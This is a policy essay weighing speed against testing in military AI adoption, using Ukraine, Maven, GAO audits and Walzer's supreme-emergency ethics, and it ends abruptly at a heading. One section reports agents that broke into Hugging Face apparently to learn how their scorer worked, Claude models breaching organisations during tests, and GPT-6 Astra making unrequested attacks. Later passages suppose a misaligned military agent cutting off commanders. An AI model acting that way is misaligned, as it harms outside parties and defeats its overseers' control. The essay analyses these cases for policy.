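Ukraine's officials are living through the kind of war that Hegseth asks his officials to imagine. Since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine has shortened its approval procedures for drones, and manufacturers revise their designs together with the units that use them. Ukrainian developers have also put air defence software into live use early. The developers of Ai-Petri, for example, tested their experimental program during real attacks on cities.

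A slow process would be dangerous in Ukraine because, as its interception figures show, jet-powered drones get through more often than slower ones. An interceptor might pass a year of trials against slower drones and still be the wrong weapon against the jet-powered drones in an attack.

The figures do not show that shorter vetting saved lives. They combine jammers, guns, missiles and interceptor drones, so they cannot be used to compare a hastily adopted system with whatever it replaced. The defence ministry's claim that a firm had automated 95% of an interception does not show it either, because it measures how little people have to do, not how often the interceptor hits. To settle the question, Ukraine would have to publish results for the same kind of attack with and without a new system, but a country under attack has good reasons to keep such results secret.

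### Lives lost while a system waits

Even so, a rough calculation shows how strong the argument for speed can be. Long-range missiles and drones killed 177 civilians in Ukraine in October 2026, or about 40 a week. Suppose a new program for assigning targets would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Four people would then die for each week the program spent in review who would have lived had it been in use, or 104 people over a 26-week review.

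That sum assumes the program works, which the review is supposed to determine. Suppose that of ten such programs, five work as hoped, three make no difference, and two do as much harm as a working one does good. Suppose also that a test of any length identifies the harmful ones. The table gives the average number of lives one program saves over the 26 weeks.

| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Use it at once, and nobody notices if it is harmful | 31 |
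| Use it at once, and withdraw it after four weeks if it is harmful | 49 |
| Test for two weeks, then use it unless it is harmful | 48 |
| Test for ten weeks, then use it unless it is harmful | 32 |
| Test for all 26 weeks | 0 |

The long review is the worst policy by far, so Hegseth is right to attack it. But a two-week test does much better than immediate use if harmful programs go unnoticed, and about as well if crews notice them within a month. The numbers are invented and leave out the rare catastrophic fault, which a two-week test would probably miss. Still, they show that the argument for immediate use depends on how soon combat exposes a bad system.

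### Combat as a test

No test range can match combat for realism or volume. The jamming, the rain and the crews' fatigue are all real. At the late-November rate of 273 drones a day, a program that assigned every target in Ukraine would handle about 8,200 in a month. A fault that affects one assignment in 10,000 would have a 56% chance of appearing at least once in that month, compared with 13% in the invented city's two-week trial.

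A fault can appear without anyone noticing. On a test range, engineers know where each target was and what the software should have done. After a real attack, they have to reconstruct both from damaged and incomplete records. Combat is therefore a good test of anything people count, such as the share of jet-powered drones that get through, but a poor test for the fault in the engineer's report, which left the count unchanged.

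Someone also has to examine the records. The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to KJZZ. Hegseth's plan relies on rapid feedback from the field, so a shortage of people who know what to look for weakens his argument.

Advocates of speed could answer by proposing a better trial, in which developers run a new program alongside the old one and compare the two after each attack. The new program would propose assignments that nobody carries out, so it could be tested against real attacks without anyone losing protection. The comparison cannot show how the attacker would respond to the new program's choices, but it would expose many simple faults within days.

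### Errors in the fallback

People who want to keep a doubtful system running often make the fair point that human crews make mistakes too. In a mass attack, crews tire and duplicate each other's work, as the Ukrainian soldier "Skif" described. A commander who compares the software with a perfect crew will switch it off too readily.

But the crews' missed intercepts are already in the calculation. They are why a stand-down leads to 105 deaths in the invented city, so an advocate who raises them as a separate argument counts them twice. Only the crews' false engagements still need to be added. If the crews have a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people on board during the two weeks, that adds two expected deaths to the 105 and barely changes the evidence bar. The bar would change much more if the crews were badly trained or the sky were crowded.

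Software and crews also fail in different patterns. If each of ten crews independently has a bad night once in a hundred, two or more will fail together on fewer than one night in 200. If ten batteries run the same software and it fails one night in a hundred, all ten fail on that night. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but a city may be able to survive ten separate lapses more easily than one night without a working defence.

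A requirement in Hegseth's January memo would reduce the problem. Program managers must buy systems with modular interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. If a city could replace faulty assignment software with a rival's program, it would lose less during a stand-down and could justify ordering a stand-down on weaker evidence. The requirement would help with both speed and caution, provided that the rival's program does not have the same fault.

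### An adversary who does not wait

NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, in a revision approved in April, says that the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions, so the doctrine is describing a possible future need.

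Evidence from Ukraine supports this argument. Russia sends jet-powered drones that get through more often, and it can exploit that weakness for as long as the defence stays the same. A defender who insists on completing a round of tests before the enemy changes anything may never manage it.

A fast enemy is a reason to update quickly, but a quick update helps only if it works. If an adversary rushes poor systems into use, a state that rushes to keep up may field systems that fail in the same way. The argument for speed also has no natural limit. There will always be an adversary who does not wait, so an official could use the argument to cancel a two-day test as easily as a two-year one. To justify skipping a test, the official would need to estimate how much the enemy would gain in the time it takes. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical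 guidelines but does not provide them.

### Borrowing the losses of a war

All these arguments are stronger for Kyiv than for Washington. The United States also fought a war with Iran in 2026, and the losses were real for American units under fire. But Hegseth applied the wartime standard to his whole department, most of which faces no nightly attack. In the invented city, the chance of danger that justifies a stand-down is a thousand times higher in war than in peace. An official who reasons "as if at war" in peacetime therefore tolerates a chance of danger a thousand times higher than the real losses warrant.

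Hegseth has a reasonable answer. A country cannot build up its AI forces in the week a war begins, so delays in peacetime may lead to more deaths later. The number depends on whether the delay is temporary or permanent. Suppose that 1,000 more people would die in a war fought with last year's software than in one fought with this year's, and that the chance of war is 2% a year. If a review delays the software for one year and the program then catches up, the expected loss is 20 lives. If slow procedures keep the software a year behind permanently, the country will have the older version whenever war comes. Over 20 years, the chance of war is about 33%, and the expected loss is about 330 lives.

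An official who pretends that war has already begun would count all 1,000 in both cases, which is three times too many for the permanent lag and 50 times too many for the single delay. Peacetime losses therefore give Hegseth a strong reason to get rid of duplicate reviews and long queues, but a much weaker one to skip a particular test, and peacetime is also when testing does the least harm.

The counter-drone memos have the same difficulty. Officials describe a surge of unauthorised flights over American bases and other sensitive sites, and some of those drones may be spying or preparing for something worse. But jammers can already disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that five departments therefore signed an agreement on counter-drone systems. Under it,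 the Federal Aviation Administration will quickly assess each proposed system and may close airspace if it wants more protection. The announcement does not mention a power to refuse a system, and the departments have not published the agreement.

Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters that the country's plan allows for "the worst possible utilization of a drone", such as an attack with explosives or a biological weapon. Planning for that is prudent. But if officials imagine the worst drone attack and only the ordinary effects of a jammer, delay will look more dangerous before anyone has estimated a probability. They would also need to consider the worst accident a jammer could cause, such as jamming an airliner on its approach to a crowded airport, and weigh both by their likelihood.

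## The case that untested systems are the greater danger

Hegseth's critics can concede that people die while a good system waits for approval, but they answer that vetting also helps a defence stop drones. An official who skips it may give crews software that performs worse than they would on their own, or good software that they refuse to use. A fault that nobody looked for may also affect every battery on the same night.

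### Whether the software beats the crews

In the invented city, the defence stopped 90 drones in 100 with the software and 75 without it. The commander can check the 90 every morning, but the 75 is a guess because the crews have not assigned targets by hand for months. If the crews would really have stopped 92, the software has been causing one extra death a day. The commander could not tell this from the interception rate, because nobody sees what the crews would have done against the same attack.

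Maven is the Pentagon's main AI project for finding objects in images and video. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in a 2024 evaluation by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Jordan Kane has advised Congress and the Pentagon, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

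The two figures don't measure speed. Software that is right 60% of the time but searches thousands of images an hour may find more real targets than an analyst who is right 84% of the time but searches a few dozen. Speed matters greatly in a mass drone attack, so interception software might well outperform the crews even if it were less accurate on each drone. But an army can only find out by measuring the speed and accuracy of both, and the Maven figures are the latest published.

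US Central Command later used the AI model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They say nobody can tell how many of the identifications were correct. The 40% error rate does not imply that 400 of the targets were mistakes, because the software had probably changed since 2024 and analysts may have removed many errors before anyone fired.

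### Crews who ignore the software, and crews who obey it

Soldiers can also reject a system that has been approved. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field. A hasty approval then gains nothing. The Pentagon has accepted part of this argument for years. In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, it said that trust would overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption.

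Suppose the city's crews ignore the software on a third of their assignments and do no better on those than they would without it. The defence then stops 85 drones a day instead of 90, and 2.5 more people die each day. A 14-day stand-down for testing leads to 70 additional deaths instead of 105, because the crews were already ignoring the software on some assignments. If the software passes and the crews start to follow it every time, 2.5 fewer people die each day, which offsets those 70 deaths after 28 days. On these numbers, a test can save more lives than it loses even if the software was sound all along.

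That depends on the crews believing the result, and Kane and Chaudhry give no example or count of operators who bypassed an untested model. They have better support for the opposite worry, automation bias, in which people defer too readily to a machine. Researchers have documented it in many settings, and a language model that writes fluently and gives exact coordinates may make it worse.

Both worries could apply to the same crew, which might follow every proposal for months and then, after one bad night, follow none. If a test showed that the software was unreliable only in heavy rain, the crew would know when to check its proposals and when to rely on them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that troops need to understand a system's limits so that they do not default to its judgement.

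### One fault in every copy

Ten batteries running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, while human crews make different mistakes on different nights. Even if both fail equally often on average, ten failures on one night can do more damage than ten spread over a year.

In the invented city, a battery that fails for a night lets through nine more drones, which kill 4.5 people on average. Suppose each of the ten batteries fails one night in a hundred. If they fail independently, the city loses an average of 0.45 lives a night. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, 90 more drones get through on one night in a hundred. If those drones kill 45 people, the average is still 0.45. But 90 hits in one night might also cut the power to every hospital and overwhelm the fire brigade, so that 450 people die. The average would then be 4.5 lives a night, even though each battery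 fails no more often than before.

An intelligent enemy makes a shared fault worse. Once the attackers notice that two drones flying close together in rain sometimes get past one battery, they can wait for rain and send pairs against all ten. They can do the same in every other city that bought the software.

Vetting is also more valuable when cities share software, because one test can protect all of them. If one city's test leads to 105 deaths and 20 cities rely on the result, the toll averages about five deaths per city.

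A state could limit the danger by installing each update in one battery first, or by buying from several firms. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most classified networks to eight. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff to match. If the same few testers cover eight suppliers, each model gets an eighth of their time. The models may also share faults if the firms trained them on similar data. For air defence, one well-tested program could be safer than eight that nobody has examined properly, though a country with enough staff to test two properly would do better still.

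### Auditors look at ten projects

GAO, the congressional audit office, published its survey of ten Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. It asked ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six respondents had identified operational risks, three did not know about later monitoring, and four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's tenets for responsible AI.

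GAO also found that the central office that helps the rest of the department apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 actions in its 2022 plan. A council meant to discuss problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of the ten components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

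Finding risks is the purpose of a safety review, so the six who had identified some are not the main concern. The four who had found none may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying. If one of their systems skipped a drone, as the city's software did, there might be no engineer to notice the line in the log.

Even so, the survey cannot support a general claim about the Pentagon, as GAO warned. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February and believed the real total was higher. If GAO had picked its ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The sample was not random, so even that range may be wrong. The auditors also relied on what officials told them and did not measure how often the systems failed, so the answers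 do not show whether projects without monitoring go wrong more often than those with it.

GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's memo of January 2026, so the answers cannot show that his push for speed weakened the checks. They suggest that some checks were already weak when he told officials to hurry. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, as KJZZ reported. An official who ignored them may not have broken any rule.

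### Testing at the pace of adoption

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many of the old system's barriers long overdue, and they would let fast-changing models onto military networks with a provisional security approval. That approval covers only whether the software endangers the network that hosts it. They would not relax the standard for how well the software does its job and how it fails. They would keep a model out of a targeting team unless it had proved its accuracy against human analysts.

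They argue that this capacity must grow as the military adopts more AI, but that it has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that independently tests new weapons roughly in half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Congress authorised a place to test AI, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. All three deadlines had passed by August 2026, but the department had set up none of them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon relies heavily on tests supplied by the companies that sell the models.

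To fill the gap, Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres, partly outside the Pentagon. The centres would compare each new version with human analysts on classified data, try to trick it, and measure how closely operators check its proposals at operational speed. Analysts at other Washington think tanks want something similar. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* names the lack of proper evaluation as the core problem of rapid adoption, and CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* calls for independent vetting by the department's own technical experts. Their agreement carries some weight, but none of them estimates how many failures better testing would have prevented.

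A contributor to War on the Rocks (2025) warned that this kind of programme may lead officials to invest in assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe and lawful, mainly so that someone can take the blame when something goes wrong. The troops would still lack tools that help them win. The warning is fair when applied to paperwork, but the tests that Kane and Chaudhry propose measure accuracy and operators' behaviour, which a commander needs to know to win.

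Frequent updates are a harder problem for advocates of testing. If a new version comes out every 30 days and testing takes 14, crews will spend almost half their time using the previous version. The harm is limited because they still have that version during the test and don't have to fall back on tired crews with radios. Suppose the new version stops 91 drones a day and the old one stops 90. A 14-day delay then leads to seven deaths, compared with 105 if crews had to work without the system. The test is therefore justified if the chance that the new version is dangerous is at least 0.07%, rather than 1.05%. At that threshold, a state under nightly attack can accept the delay of vetting most updates. The exception is an update that fixes a serious weakness, such as one the enemy has just begun to exploit.

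None of this would help the city's commander tonight. Kane and Chaudhry would give their reform two years to show results, and a country at war may not have that long. Their case is strongest for a state like the United States, which can build test centres before it needs them.

### A Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated across the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to act. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the episode public in September.

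*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' account of a CNN story, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials took a closer look.

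The evidence comes from people CNN did not name. The Pentagon did not respond to questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Other outlets repeated the story but do not seem to have confirmed it independently.

If the account is right, the military nearly used force against something that was not the threat it seemed, which is the same kind of error as a false engagement. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". A one in 1,000 chance of a war that killed 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, about as many as would die in the invented city during a two-week stand-down. Spending another hour on the original cargo records would have done little harm by comparison, unless the ship was about to get away.

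Testing the chatbot beforehand might have revealed that it misreads cargo records. But the second step, in which AI made a guess look like a finished report, was a failure of procedure. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems said there is no single standard for checking the systems' output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. An analyst would need a few minutes to follow a rule that every such report must carry a label and the original records.

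It is also unclear whether the analyst used a government system or a commercial chatbot. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how troops in wartime informally adopt immediately useful tools that nobody has vetted for security or reliability. If that happened here, stricter vetting of official systems would not have prevented the error. Stricter vetting might have made the error more likely, because people who wait months for an approved tool will find another. Advocates of vetting therefore also have reason to want it done quickly.

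The last-minute check worked because a boarding takes hours to prepare. An officer who confirms drone interceptions has only seconds, so in air defence most of the checking must happen before the attack.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The chatbot seems to have made an ordinary mistake, and the incident is no evidence of misalignment. Officials could long dismiss misalignment as speculation because it was hard to point to an AI system that had competently done something its operators did not want. In 2026 that dismissal became much harder to sustain for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code and operating computers.

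In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked.

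Anthropic, another developer, disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%. OpenAI later shelved the release of a successor that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

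Several of these results come from conditions that made the behaviour more likely. The British testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyber attacks, and the organisations that Anthropic's models breached might not have been affected if people had configured the tests properly. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would exceed its instructions in everyday use. But the break-in at Hugging Face was real, and it happened at a company with more expertise in controlling AI agents than most armies have.

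### From agents to interceptors

The software in the invented city could not have done any of this. It receives radar tracks and proposes which battery should fire at which drone. It cannot write programs or send messages to other companies, and it finishes each decision in seconds. A system with so few possible actions has far fewer ways to go wrong, and engineers can list most of them in advance.

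The agents' apparent interest in the scoring program has a closer parallel in air defence. The assignment software that targets easy drones over empty fields would also be optimising for its score, although it has no general intelligence or concept of being tested and could not hide anything on purpose. A test that counted protected people and power stations, instead of drones shot down, would probably reveal this flaw.

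The evidence about agents applies more directly to the battle-management AI agents that Hegseth's January memo also covers. These might read reports, write orders and use other programs, as the agents in the 2026 tests did. The evidence also applies more directly to an agent that writes updates to the interception software, because such an agent could introduce a fault into that narrow system from outside.

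There appears to be no public case of operators finding that a fielded military system was misaligned. Advocates of speed can fairly cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because armies keep failures secret and a misaligned system may look successful. Suppose armies use 100 systems that could be misaligned, and the public would eventually learn of one in ten of those that are. The table gives the chance that the public would have heard of no cases.

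| Share of systems that are misaligned | Chance of no public case |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 20% | 13% |

The silence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a fifth of such systems are misaligned. But it hardly helps to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, and the decision in the invented city depends on a difference of about that size.

### A harm without a probability

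Advocates of speed have a strong reply. Ukraine can count the drones that get through and the people they kill, but nobody can say how likely it is that a particular interception program is misaligned. If officials may shut down a defence because of a harm whose probability nobody can estimate, they can shut down any defence, because someone can always imagine a worse harm. People would then die in attacks that the defence might have stopped.

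The reply works well against a vague suspicion that no available test could confirm, but less well against ordinary unreliability, which testers can measure. The Maven evaluation produced a number, and a trial of the city's software in heavy rain would too. So the critics have a stronger case when they argue from faults like merged radar tracks than from misalignment.

With the losses assumed for the invented city, keeping the software on makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 1.05%. A commander who says the chance is unknown but leaves the software running is acting as if it were below 1.05%, and should be able to justify that assumption.

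Officials can count the drones that got through last night, but they can only estimate the harm of standing the system down. That harm depends on how many more drones would get through if the crews took over, and in this case the crews are out of practice. The harm of keeping an untested system running is also an estimate, though the estimate about the crews is easier to check, for example with an exercise.

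Officials sometimes lack the probability because they skipped the test that would have provided it. If they could then cite the missing number as a reason to carry on, the least tested systems would be the hardest to challenge. That argument is more reasonable from a country that was attacked before it could test anything than from one that had years of peace to run tests.

A record of successful use fills the gap more slowly than people expect. Suppose the city's software has run for 180 nights without a false engagement. A statistical rule of thumb for such cases is to divide three by the number of trials, which gives about 1.7% a night as the highest reasonably plausible rate. At that rate, the software would make about six false engagements over the next year, though the true rate may well be zero. Engineers could narrow the range without weakening the defence by running a copy of the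 software on recordings of past attacks, with airliners and friendly aircraft added to the radar picture.

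## The case for a narrow exception in a supreme emergency

Advocates of speed and advocates of testing both decide how much evidence to require by comparing likely deaths, and either side can change the requirement by changing an estimate. The third camp prefers a rule with an exception only for a supreme emergency. Philosophers developed the argument for such an exception to judge the deliberate bombing of civilians, which is much worse than deploying software hastily, so the argument needs adapting before it can help the city's commander.

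### Churchill's memo on Norway

In 1939 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, wanted to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway because ships carried Swedish iron ore through them to Germany. The Foreign Office objected that this would violate Norway's neutrality. Churchill answered in a memo to the cabinet that "the letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" those who defend it.

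Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that no such emergency existed. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the cabinet was hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avert defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its supply of ore for the rest of the war. Churchill had therefore declared a supreme emergency too early, and neutral Norway suffered for it.

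### The bombing of German cities

Walzer accepts the exception for the two years after the defeat of France in the summer of 1940, when German armies were winning everywhere. He thinks the danger was then imminent, and that defeat would have been catastrophic because the Nazis enslaved and murdered whole peoples. Britain also had no other way of striking back. All three conditions must hold. A state about to lose a province does not qualify, because the danger is close but ordinary, nor does a state facing a terrible danger that is still far off, because it has time for other measures.

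Britain's bombers were its only means of attacking Germany, and they were very inaccurate. According to a 1941 study that Walzer cites, about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all aircraft sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The bombers could hit little smaller than a large city. From late 1940 the air force told crews to aim at city centres, and by early 1942 it had forbidden them to aim at docks or factories.

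Walzer calls the decision a wager, in which the crime is certain but the leader can only hope it will prevent an immeasurable evil. The leader must first study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives. Even then the killing is wrong, because the victims have done nothing to lose their right to life, and the leader must accept "the burdens of criminality". According to Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Walzer therefore approved of the government's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who had commanded the bombers.

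The permission was also temporary. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The bombing went on until 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans it killed died after the emergency had passed, so Walzer considers their deaths unjustified. He also condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, because the United States was not facing defeat in 1945 and its own demand for unconditional surrender would have caused the slaughter it claimed to be preventing.

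### Objections to Walzer

Bellamy argues that British leaders did have a choice. Senior airmen had favoured attacks on cities since 1918 and spent 20 years preparing for them. In the early 1930s, John Slessor proposed that the air force should attack an enemy's supply lines and support the army. If his superiors had listened, ministers would have had more options in 1940. The bombing did little to stop the German army, and German production was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942. Bellamy concludes that when a state seems to have no alternative, it is usually because of an earlier choice of its own.

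This objection also applies to an air defence whose crews are out of practice, so people should be suspicious of an army that pleads necessity year after year.

Bellamy also fears abuse, since almost any government at war can persuade itself that it faces destruction. He says Serb forces in Bosnia and Kosovo could have made this claim, although he does not find it plausible. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that the exception is "tightly cabined" because the state must be fighting a just war and the attacks must be genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. These conditions make the exception narrow in principle, but they cannot stop a frightened government from misapplying it.

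Bellamy and Lund also disagree about whether Walzer contradicts himself. Bellamy objects that Walzer treats civilians' rights as fundamental and then lets a calculation of consequences override them. Lund argues that Walzer never relied on a single principle and always gave weight to the survival of political communities.

The philosopher Brian Orend calls a supreme emergency a moral tragedy because a leader must either kill civilians or abandon their own people, and both are grave wrongs. He thinks the instinct to survive will drive the leader to kill. The killing would still be wrong, but duress may excuse it, much as it might excuse a terrified man who grabs a bystander as a shield.

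Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, answers that governments do not decide in a state of animal terror. British leaders debated the bombing in committees, under conditions that allowed careful thought, and colleagues would have excluded anyone in such a state. He would replace Walzer's exception with one for "moral disaster", which has a similar structure but is more specific and much harder to satisfy. He considers the deliberate killing of civilians "almost absolutely wrong" and the bombing of German cities an atrocity that no emergency could justify.

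Primoratz's point about committees is useful for vetting. An officer with seconds to confirm an interception might plead duress, but an official who cancels a two-week trial cannot, because anyone with time to call a meeting has time to record the threat, the rejected alternatives and when the permission ends.

Others doubt that Walzer's argument can serve as a rule. Parsons and Wilson (2020) summarise two such doubts in their edited volume *Walzer and War*. Jeremy Waldron reads Walzer's chapter as a meditation on the limits of regulating war, not as a doctrine that commanders could apply. Henry Shue argues that rules of combat should have no exceptions, because people under extreme stress cannot reliably apply complicated rules, even if those rules look better in theory. Shue's worry is less serious for vetting, since officials usually decide on waivers away from the fighting. But they would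 still need clearer conditions than "catastrophic" and "imminent".

### From deliberate killing to imposed risk

Walzer's exception overrides the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, so only something extraordinary could justify using it. People who switch on an untested interception program put airline passengers at risk but don't intend to kill them, and rules about risk are more flexible. Walzer compares these rules to the standards a gas company must observe when it works on the pipes under a street. Residents have a right to very strict precautions, but if a neighbouring street is about to explode, the workmen may relax them without violating anyone's rights.

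On this view, a commander who shortens a test because drones are coming does not need a supreme emergency to justify it. In *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Coleman (2015) argues that even Walzer's own cases need no special doctrine. He says that people already understand when they may violate some rights to protect others, and that a supreme emergency is an important example of such a case.

The ordinary rules still restrict soldiers, however. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, soldiers may cause civilian deaths that they foresee but do not intend, if the military gain justifies them. Walzer finds this too permissive and adds that soldiers must try to reduce those deaths and accept some risk to themselves. In the First World War, a British soldier, Frank Richards, shouted into cellars before throwing in bombs, in case civilians were hiding there, although Germans inside could have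 come out shooting. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew dangerously low to hit fewer of their compatriots. Walzer calls this standard "due care" and holds that soldiers must meet it even if the comparison of deaths already favours the attack.

A commander who keeps doubtful software running would therefore at least have to warn the airlines. It is less clear that the commander must also keep the software out of the airliners' corridor, because that would put residents at greater risk, whereas Richards and the French pilots took the extra risk themselves. If the restriction lets one more drone through each week, it kills 26 residents a year at half a death per drone, and it might save an average of ten passengers. Soldiers have a duty to accept danger for the sake of civilians, which residents do not share. The army could take on more of the risk itself by posting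 mobile gun crews under the corridor, where they would be more exposed.

Bellamy would relax this duty in a supreme emergency. He never allows deliberate attacks on civilians, but he would let a state facing destruction put its soldiers' safety ahead of enemy civilians'. Pilots could fly higher and drop more bombs, as long as they aimed at important military targets. He thinks fewer civilians would probably die than under Walzer's exception, but concedes that he cannot prove it. The third camp can therefore reject Walzer's excuse for murder and still hold that a supreme emergency permits more risk than an ordinary war. However, Bellamy was writing about enemy civilians, and untested air defence software mostly endangers neutral foreigners and the people it protects.

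An approval given in an emergency should also lapse when circumstances change. In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) point out that precision is a property of a weapon, whereas proportionality depends on the context. They are discussing whether autonomous weapons make wars more likely, but the distinction also applies to emergency approvals. Software may be worth its risks over a city under attack but not six months later, when the attacks have stopped.

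### Who bears the risk

The residents who might die because of faulty software are also the people it defends. They might well accept the risk if someone asked them, though a government at war has reasons not to publicise a possible fault. Passengers on a foreign airliner and villagers across the border where stray interceptors come down face the risk without the protection. Their position resembles that of the Norwegians in 1940. Walzer insisted that the justice of Britain's cause gave it no claim on Norwegian lives.

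Coleman describes a supreme emergency as one in which a state violates the rights of people to whom it has only a general duty, in order to protect people to whom it has a specific one. That specific duty may justify a government in rescuing its own citizens first, but it does not justify ignoring foreign deaths. In the invented city, where a dangerous system would kill 10,000 people, a government that ignored them would raise its threshold for a stand-down from 1.05% to 1.3% if 2,000 of the victims were foreigners, and to 10.5% if 9,000 were. It would thus tolerate the most doubt about a system that did most of its damage abroad.

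The government can sometimes shift the risk from foreigners back to its own country. If it closes the airspace over the city, its own economy suffers, but foreign passengers are safe.

Walzer values political communities partly because each generation hands a way of life on to the next, so people not yet born would also lose a great deal if the state fell. They would lose little from a bad interception program, which engineers can replace. An AI agent that drafts orders and runs other software may be harder to remove once officers have forgotten how to work without it, so skipping its vetting could affect people who never faced the emergency.

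### When the system threatens the state

In Walzer's wager, a leader risks a limited wrong to avoid an unlimited evil. The city's interception software fits that pattern because the country would survive even a dangerous fault. A battle-management agent with access to missile units might not fit it. If misaligned, the agent might cut commanders off from their own forces or attack a nuclear-armed neighbour, so by deploying it the state could be risking one catastrophe to avoid another.

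Suppose the two catastrophes are equally bad and independent. Without the agent, the state has a 30% chance of being destroyed, and a sound agent would lower that to 20%. If *q* is the chance that the agent itself destroys the state, the total risk of using it is 20% + 80% × *q*, which is below 30% as long as *q* is below 12.5%. The table shows the same calculation for less desperate states, with a sound agent removing a third of the danger in each row.

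| Situation | Danger without the agent | Danger with a sound agent | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent defeat | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Long war | 3% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Peacetime rivalry | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A state on the edge of defeat can thus accept over a hundred times as much risk from the agent as one in a peacetime rivalry. This supports Walzer's condition that the danger must be close. But desperation alone is not enough. If the agent reduced the danger only from 30% to 29%, the highest acceptable *q* would be 1.4%, even if defeat were imminent. Officials who invoke an emergency therefore have to show that the system would substantially reduce the danger, which is difficult if nobody has tested it.

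The limits would be lower still if the agent could also ruin other countries, which might then have an emergency of their own. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether the idea is neutral, meaning that a state's enemies could use it too. A neighbour might believe that the agent was about to start a nuclear war and that only an attack on its data centres could prevent this. A government that had claimed an exception for itself could dispute the neighbour's facts but could hardly object to the form of the argument.

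### A city about to fall

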